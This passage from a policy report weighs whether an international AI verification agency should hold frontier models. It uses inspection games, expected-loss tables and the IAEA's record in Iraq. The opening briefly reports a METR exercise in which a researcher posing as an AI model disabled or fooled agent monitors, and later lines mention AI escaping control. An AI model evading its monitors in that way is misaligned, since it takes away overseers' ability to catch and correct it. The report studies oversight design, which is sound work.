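METR has found something similar with the monitoring systems that developers use to watch their own AI agents. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers, playing the part of an AI model, disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, so their access to information mattered more in that exercise than their capability.

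The opposite case also occurs. An agency may have the right to copy all the records in a data centre but be able to read only a small fraction of them. An analysis model would then help a great deal, while more access would only add to the records it could not read.

A trusted model could sometimes gain access that a person would never get. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival states might jointly build an "evaluations bot" to run tests on a model's weights and report only the results. Brundage and colleagues would let AI systems summarise material too sensitive to show auditors directly. Both ideas depend on each state trusting that the other has not tampered with the system. Scher and Thiergart are also unsure whether AI systems can be made competent and trustworthy enough.

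### Iraq before 1991

The IAEA's greatest failure happened because its inspectors had too little authority to look. During the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and confirmed that the uranium Iraq had declared was there. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich other uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at the same centre that were not on the inspectors' list.

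The IAEA had the power to request special inspections elsewhere but had never used it to search for undeclared sites. Governments had designed the system to confirm that a state's declared material stayed in peaceful use, and the IAEA did that competently.

After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. Within three months they had photographed trucks carrying calutrons, large machines for enriching uranium. Information from a defector and from national intelligence agencies helped the inspectors find them. Calutrons were an old technology, which the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and the inspectors needed no new instrument to recognise them.

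A frontier model might have helped inspectors by comparing trade records. Iraq bought equipment from many foreign companies, and the comparison could have suggested that some of the purchases fitted an enrichment programme. A model that read only Iraq's declarations would not have helped much, because the figures for the declared uranium were correct. In either case, inspectors would still have needed the right to enter the buildings, which a model could not have given them.

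As a result, from 1997 states could accept an Additional Protocol that gave the IAEA more information and access to more places. Krawec describes how the IAEA now compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with information from elsewhere, such as satellite pictures and tips from other governments. An AI agency could cross-check in the same way without any frontier model. Its analysis model could not detect a secret data centre if no record from the centre reached the agency, but an electricity company's accounts or a shipment of chips might still reveal it.

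### How far an open-weight model would fall behind

An open-weight model is the obvious compromise, since it is already public and theft is not a concern. Its main disadvantage is that open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the lag was about four months. AISI put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

A four-month lag may hardly matter for reading job records. It probably corresponds to a much smaller gap than the 400 points in Engels and colleagues' estimates. The agency could also train the model on examples of real and disguised jobs, which might make up for some of the difference.

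The lag matters more when abilities are growing quickly. The length of task that models can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to METR. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the best model can, and one seven months behind, half as long. Growth has been faster since 2024. If the length doubles every four months, an open-weight model seven months behind can handle tasks only about 30 per cent as long as the frontier model can.

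Inspectors using an open-weight model could therefore miss a deception that had become possible only in the past few months, or misjudge what the latest models could do with a newly discovered software flaw. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, which widens the gap. If a laboratory has used its newest model for three months and the agency's model is four months behind the best released one, the inspectors are seven months behind the laboratory.

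An agreement could widen the gap between the agency's model and developers' private models. If states banned publishing weights above some level of ability but let developers continue in private, the agency's model would stay at that level while the private models improved. If states froze private development too, the gap would stop growing, and new open-weight models could narrow it until they reached the level at which publication was banned.

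None of this helps much with an ability ban, because testing an open-weight model only shows what that model can do, and the developer's unreleased model may be quite different. Inspectors would still need at least query access to the unreleased model. They could prepare by trying out their tests in private on the open-weight model, with full access to its internals.

### Accusations that inspectors cannot check

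A strong analysis model can also lead inspectors to suspect violations that did not happen. Suppose a data centre runs a million jobs a year, and ten of them belong to a secret training run. Suppose also that a model flags 90 per cent of the secret jobs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. It would produce nine correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be right. If each warning took two hours to check, checking them all would take one inspector more than a year of full-time work.

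A better model that wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of the year's jobs would produce about 100 false warnings. Checking these and the nine correct warnings, 109 in all, would take about 218 hours.

Overloaded inspectors may also let real violations through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who becomes less careful as warnings pile up. In the model, sending more warnings beyond some point makes the system less safe, because the reviewer starts approving things without checking them properly. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, which the study did not test on real people. But the assumption is plausible enough that an agency should measure how many warnings its own staff can handle.

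Innocent differences between declared and measured computation can look like cheating. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator may have hidden a second run, or it may have repeated some calculations to save memory, which is common. An inspector who knows about this practice can ask to see the code.

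Cases are harder when a more capable model finds a pattern across a million records that no inspector can follow. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones harder to catch.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government said Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors examined the tubes and related documents, interviewed Iraqi staff, and found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. Their finding did not prevent the war, but other governments could weigh it because it concerned objects and documents that people could examine.

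An advantage of using an open-weight model is that the accused state could download it, run it on the same records and check whether it gave the same answer. The state could not do this with a frontier model that only the agency was allowed to use. Repeating the analysis would show whether the agency had reported the model's answer honestly, though both runs could contain the same mistake.

The agreement could bar the agency from reporting a violation until inspectors had confirmed it in a way they could explain without the model, such as by rerunning a suspicious job or finding the chips that ran it. Some real violations would then go unreported because only the model had detected them.

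## When do the risks outweigh the blind spots?

Frontier models would help the agency find violations but would also create the hazards described so far. The table compares the five arrangements on both counts. The ratings are this report's judgement, based on the evidence for each hazard, and they rank the arrangements against one another. They assume that the agreement limits both training runs and dangerous abilities, and that the agency obtains all its models in the same way.

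| Arrangement | Theft | Leakage | Abuse of power | Test accidents | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | Low: there are no weights to take | Low: people read few records and remember less | Low: the agency has only an ordinary inspectorate's powers | None: inspectors test nothing | High: inspectors cannot test abilities or read most records |
| Open-weight model | None: the weights are public | Medium: the model reads secret records, but on the agency's machines | Low: anyone can run the same model | Low: the agency can work offline | High for ability bans, medium for records |
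| Query access | Low: a thief can take logins and answers but no weights | High: the host sees the questions and any records sent with them | Medium: the host can stop misuse, but also inspections | High: tests need a live connection | Medium: inspectors mostly just ask questions |
| Joint custody | Medium: one more site has the weights, but no party can copy them alone | Low: only agreed answers leave | Low: several parties must consent | Low: tests run offline | Low: deep tests are possible, though a party can delay them |
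| Own copy | High: one more holder, and a tempting one | Medium: records stay inside, but so do transcripts | High: a few insiders could use the model | Low: tests can run offline | Low: deep tests are possible at any time |

Inspectors could discover about as much under joint custody as they could if the agency had its own copy of a model, but a thief or a corrupt director could do much more harm with that copy.

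Query access works much better for models the agency inspects than for models it uses to analyze records, because the host of an analysis model would receive another state's records. The agency could therefore query the models it inspects and analyze records with an open-weight model on its own machines. It would then hold no secret weights, but its tests would still need a connection to the host and would be shallower than tests run with the weights.

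The ratings for joint custody are the least certain, since nobody has built such a facility for rival states. IFP, an American think tank, points out that equipment for verifying a data centre can give attackers new ways in. It therefore wants the United States to build its most secure cluster and its most verifiable one separately, but a jointly held facility would have to be both. IFP also cites a RAND estimate that a full-scale secure data centre for running models would cost $277 million to $345 million. RAND was highly confident that such a centre could protect weights for five years with existing hardware, but the centre in IFP's plan would serve the American government, and China would have no say in how it was secured.

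### A simple inspection game

Inspectors can deter a state from cheating even if they might not catch it, as long as the state thinks cheating isn't worth the risk. Game theorists study this with *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has a motive to break the rules.

In the simplest version, a state gains G if it cheats undetected, loses P if inspectors catch it, and gets nothing if it complies. If the detection probability is p, the state can expect cheating to bring

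(1 − p) × G − p × P

If a state gains G from undetected cheating and loses P when caught, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pP on average, where p is the probability of detection. The state cheats when this is positive, which means when p is below G/(G + P). With G = 10 and P = 20, the threshold is one third. At a detection probability of 20 per cent, cheating is worth 8 − 4 = 4. At 30 per cent it is still worth 7 − 6 = 1, so raising the probability from 20 to 30 per cent catches more cheats but deters nobody. At 40 per cent it is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and the state complies.

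A frontier model is therefore most valuable if it raises the chance of detection past the threshold, but cheaper methods may sometimes do the same. Scher and Thiergart argue that checks which are weak on their own can work well together. If a power meter and a whistleblower scheme each had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a secret training run, together they would have a 36 per cent chance, which is enough to pass the threshold here.

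Among other simplifications, the game gives the state only one way to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a rational state would cheat in the way least likely to be discovered. If an analysis model raised the chance of detecting cheating in declared data centres to 40 per cent, but inspectors had only a 25 per cent chance of finding an undeclared data centre, the state would build an undeclared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that inspectors could detect a facility equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and does not establish the smallest facility they could find.

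The game also assumes that someone punishes a state caught cheating, but a frontier model can't make governments more willing to confront a powerful state. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection and leaves the response open. If the other parties acted on only half of the violations they discovered, and the state kept its gain the rest of the time, the threshold would rise from one third to two thirds.

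The simple game also leaves out false accusations, which *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) discusses as a feature of more realistic versions. If inspectors wrongly accuse a law-abiding state 10 per cent of the time, and the state loses the full 20 when accused, complying is worth −2 instead of 0. The detection threshold then rises to 40 per cent. A model that raised detection from 30 to 40 per cent but also produced false accusations at that rate would give the state no clear reason to comply.

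*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an older arms control problem, in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of visits over a longer period and the other side can count them. If a treaty allowed three visits a year and inspectors used the last one in September, no visits would be left to deter cheating in the autumn. A model that read records all year would close that gap, but so would a meter that ran all year. In the same study, an inspector who can commit to a random plan in advance deters cheating for as long as inspections remain.

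Finally, G is not fixed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification can stabilise an agreement by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. A model that detects a secret run in its second week rather than its sixth month makes cheating less rewarding as well as riskier.

### Deterrence that weakens with time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a fuller game in which two countries pause frontier development and each could secretly resume. In the main example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out undetected, and 1.0 if the other discovers the breakout in time and the race restarts. Breaking out therefore gains it 0.7 or loses it 1.5, so the formula above gives a threshold of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

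At that threshold, a country that tried to break out anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. That may be tolerable if governments always calculate as the model assumes. A party that fears a reckless leader might want the chance of success below 10 per cent, which would take about six times as much monitoring. But each country in the game pays for monitoring and won't pay more than the agreement is worth to it. On Gan's numbers, the most monitoring both would accept at the start of the pause still gives a breakout a 51 per cent chance of success.

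The pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, because both countries keep adding chips. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later. The chance that monitoring exposes the attempt in time would fall from 32 to 17 per cent. Gan finds that the agreement can hold for 18.9 months in this example, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

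The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown". Even Gan's cheaper monitoring would cover only about half of those five years.

An analysis model that did the work of many inspectors could reduce the cost of monitoring and so prolong the agreement. But Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not what a state loses by exposing its secrets. If a model halved monitoring costs but made the parties fear espionage, the agreement might not last any longer. Gan also chose the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, so the dates are not forecasts.

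### Adding up the losses

Another way to compare the arrangements is to multiply the chance of each bad outcome by the harm it would do. All the numbers in this example are invented. In the baseline, an agency without frontier models misses a violation in 20 per cent of years, and each missed violation does 100 units of harm. The theft of a model also does 100 units of harm, a serious leak does 20 and a serious abuse of power does 300. The example leaves out test accidents because both arrangements can run tests offline.

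| Yearly expected loss or saving | Own copy | Joint custody |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 5% × 100 = 5 | 1% × 100 = 1 |
| Leakage | 10% × 20 = 2 | 4% × 20 = 0.8 |
| Abuse of power | 1% × 300 = 3 | 0.3% × 300 = 0.9 |
| Total added loss | 10 | 2.7 |
| Missed violations | From 20% to 12%, saving 8 | From 20% to 14%, saving 6 |
| Net result | A loss of 2 | A gain of 3.3 |

Giving the body its own copy of the models catches more violations here but does more harm than good. This option would break even if a missed violation did 125 units of harm, since 8 per cent of 125 is 10. Joint custody would break even at only 45 units.

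The figure of 125 makes own copy look better than it should, though, because it compares own copy with having no frontier model. Moving from joint custody to own copy adds 7.3 to the expected losses and reduces missed violations by a further 2 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if the loss from a missed violation exceeds 365. An agency that can get joint custody should therefore need a much stronger reason to ask for its own copy.

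The inspection game suggests that the reduction in undetected cheating would not be smooth either. Suppose a state tries to cheat one year in four as long as it expects to gain from cheating. With 20 per cent detection, it cheats undetected in 20 per cent of years. Raising detection to 30 per cent lowers this to 17.5 per cent, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, which would not quite outweigh the risk of joint custody. Raising detection to 40 per cent crosses the threshold, so the state stops trying to cheat. The reduction is then 20 points, which would outweigh the risk of either arrangement.

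#### Rare and irreversible losses

Calculations like these work well for car insurers, who see thousands of accidents a year and can correct their estimates. An international agency might suffer one serious abuse of power in its lifetime, or none. If the true chance of an abuse is 1 per cent a year, the agency has a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first decade without one. If it is 0.3 per cent a year, that chance rises to 97 per cent. Ten years without an abuse would therefore barely help anyone tell which rate is correct.

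The answer still depends on whether giving the body its own copy adds more risk than it removes. If the chance of abuse is 0.3 per cent, the copy adds 7.9 and removes 8, so it is just worth having. If the chance is 3 per cent, it adds 16, twice what it removes.

Irreversible losses are a further problem because better years cannot make up for them. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, and a state that used a secret model to gain a decisive military advantage might never give up that advantage. Someone who thinks a missed violation could end in catastrophe might put its harm at 10,000. Own copy would then justify its risks by preventing just one missed violation in a thousand years, and it would easily beat joint custody.

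But a thief might use a stolen model for the same forbidden project. If the harm from a theft is also set at 10,000, giving the body its own copy prevents 800 in harm and adds 505, a net gain of 295. Joint custody prevents 600 and adds 101.7, a net gain of about 498. The case for giving the body its own copy over joint custody therefore depends on a cheating member being much more dangerous than a thief, which is hard to believe when the most capable thieves are likely to be states too.

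### The promise that inspectors are checking

A frontier model would add little to inspectors' ability to enforce a cap on the size of training runs. If it reduced missed violations only from 20 to 19 per cent, that 1-point reduction would be smaller than the risk either arrangement adds. Under a ban on particular abilities, inspectors with no access to the models might miss 60 per cent of violations, and joint custody might cut that by 38 points, to 22 per cent. Query access might achieve much of that reduction without storing the weights anywhere new.

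*Verification for International AI Governance* rates several kinds of agreement by how well states could check them. States could already verify that a shared AI project was using its pooled resources properly. They could not yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious work. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to check even then, mainly because armed forces would not let rivals look closely enough, and giving the agency a better model would not change that.

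These judgements are deliberately cautious. They assume that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly and that intelligence agencies use the same technology for secret work.

### Two parties or nearly everyone

Two rivals can inspect each other without an agency. For thirteen years, the United States stationed thirty inspectors beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to watch every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and it shows what states have done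 rather than what worked best.

Plan A follows the two-party pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that both countries would help audit chip sales, and reports the plan's estimate that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

The United States and China already have capable models. Giving an agency one too would create another target for thieves, and the only new ability either country would gain is reading the other's records. Neither would want its rival's model reading its records inside its own borders. A model that both had examined, running in a sealed room, would be enough for that task.

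An agency with nearly 200 members would be more useful than a smaller one, but harder to protect. Most members have no frontier models, so they could not do the agency's work themselves or check its conclusions. But each new member might place a spy on the staff. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of getting a spy access to the weights, the annual risk of at least one succeeding would be 2 per cent with two members and 85 per cent with 190. Letting the nationals of only ten members near the weights would reduce the risk to about 10 per cent, but the other 180 members would have to take the findings on trust.

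Some members would also want to use the models. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, recently held its first summit in Beijing. There, an Iranian official called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An inspectorate that stored the world's best models would get the same request every year, and its members might have the votes to grant it.

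The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests drawing verifiers from countries such as Australia that have no frontier developers. Such a country has no developer of its own to favour and no frontier programme that a rival's secrets could improve. This is a good argument for letting its verifiers read a developer's files, but a weaker one for letting them guard the weights, because a country without a frontier model has the most to gain from taking one.

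### When the capability has already spread

If a comparable model were public, the loss from theft in the example would fall to nearly nothing. Giving the agency its own copy would then add 5 and save 8, a net saving of 3. Joint custody would add 1.7 and save 6, a net saving of 4.3, so it would still come out slightly ahead. But the agency could also download the public model for its analysis.

IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months. It adds that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may fall tenfold each year, so dangerous abilities will eventually spread widely. On those figures, a model too sensitive for the agency to hold in January might be fairly safe to hold the following winter. The agency could start with query access to each new model and ask for deeper access as the model aged, though inspectors most need deep access before a release.

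Wide diffusion makes the agency's copy of a model safer to hold, but it also makes the agreement harder to enforce. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely for this reason, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). If hundreds of groups could train a forbidden model, the agency would not have enough inspectors to check them all.

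### States that would stay away

An agency can inspect only the states that let it in. Suppose ten states could break the agreement and are equally likely to do so. An agency without copies of secret frontier models detects 35 per cent of violations, and all ten states join. An agency with copies detects 50 per cent of violations in the states that join, but three refuse because they fear theft or spying. Across all ten states, the second agency also detects 35 per cent. If a fourth state stays out, that falls to 30 per cent, which is worse than the first agency's rate.

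Losing either the United States or China would probably end the agreement. These two states also have the strongest reasons to object, because they would have to expose the models of their leading developers. Neither signed the September call for a new body.

Saudi Arabia's recent nuclear agreement shows that states will bargain over how intrusive inspections are, and that an agency may accept weaker terms to gain access. The country accepted inspections at short notice, but only at sites it has declared, and it has not signed the Additional Protocol, which would let inspectors go elsewhere. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief* reports that IAEA chief Rafael Grossi called the terms "very satisfactory" and that the agency's board approved them, although the Saudi crown prince has said his country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. Grossi was running for UN secretary-general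 and needed American support, so his praise is weak evidence that the terms are good enough.

Having frontier models could also help the agency attract members. A government with no AI institute might join to get early warning about what American and Chinese systems can do. But it would need only the test results, which the agency could share without holding the weights.

### The case for a capable inspectorate

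The best argument for a capable agency is that a weak one may be worse than none. If inspectors cannot test a model properly, they may certify a dangerous one, and governments that trust the certificate will take fewer precautions. The United States and China could still assess the model themselves, but other countries would be relying on an agency that depended on the developer.

An agency with its own copy of a frontier model could also act when speed matters most. If a dispute led a host or joint-custody partner to block a test, the agency could still finish it that evening. If a forbidden model might be able to escape human control, the parties may not have time to negotiate over access.

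Staffing strengthens the argument. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that cannot hire enough senior engineers may need strong models to do some of their work, and would then have fewer employees who could refuse an improper order.

Scher and colleagues come closest to this view, since their draft agreement would let its technical body ask for copies of models. Others, including the leaders who signed the September statement, come near it without going that far. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a forum of Western and Chinese scientists, calls for independent audits and an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes independent tests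 of the largest training runs, carried out mainly by national institutes. An agency could do most of what these proposals call for through query access or joint custody.

### The case for a limited inspectorate

The argument for limits is that models would be hard to take away from an agency that had built its staff, budget and prestige around them. Inspectors who need a model for only a week can borrow access for that particular test instead. Any agency that failed would leave some violations undiscovered, but one that kept the models could also lose control of every developer's best model or use them against a member state.

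Limits also make the agency easier for states to join, and deterrence may require little more than chip counts, meters and whistleblowers if together they raise the chance of detection above the threshold. Coe and Vaynman describe a bargain in which inspections must reveal enough but not too much, which favours an agency that learns little beyond whether a state is complying.

*Verification for International AI Governance* comes close to this position. It outlines a scheme that would put narrow-purpose verification equipment in ordinary data centres, while sensitive computations could be run privately in a single data centre that all sides check. Under this scheme, the agency would not need its own general-purpose model.

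IFP comes close to this too. Its list of promising technologies includes "AI inspectors", trusted systems that would work behind an information barrier and have their memory wiped afterwards. It admits that the inspected side could prepare files designed to fool such a system and expects a constant contest between the two, so it would combine several methods and check whether they agree. One of its criteria for near-term policy is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. But IFP is advising the American government and wants to extend the American lead, so Beijing would have reason to be somewhat suspicious of its preference for limits.

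Andersson Sundén and colleagues fall between the two camps. They want a new inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. An unusual reading would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

A limited agency is weakest where the agreement bans AI abilities rather than large training runs. Its rules would need regular revision because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still use rules from 1997. It also relies on equipment that does not exist yet, and IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on the technology, a figure it calls optimistic.
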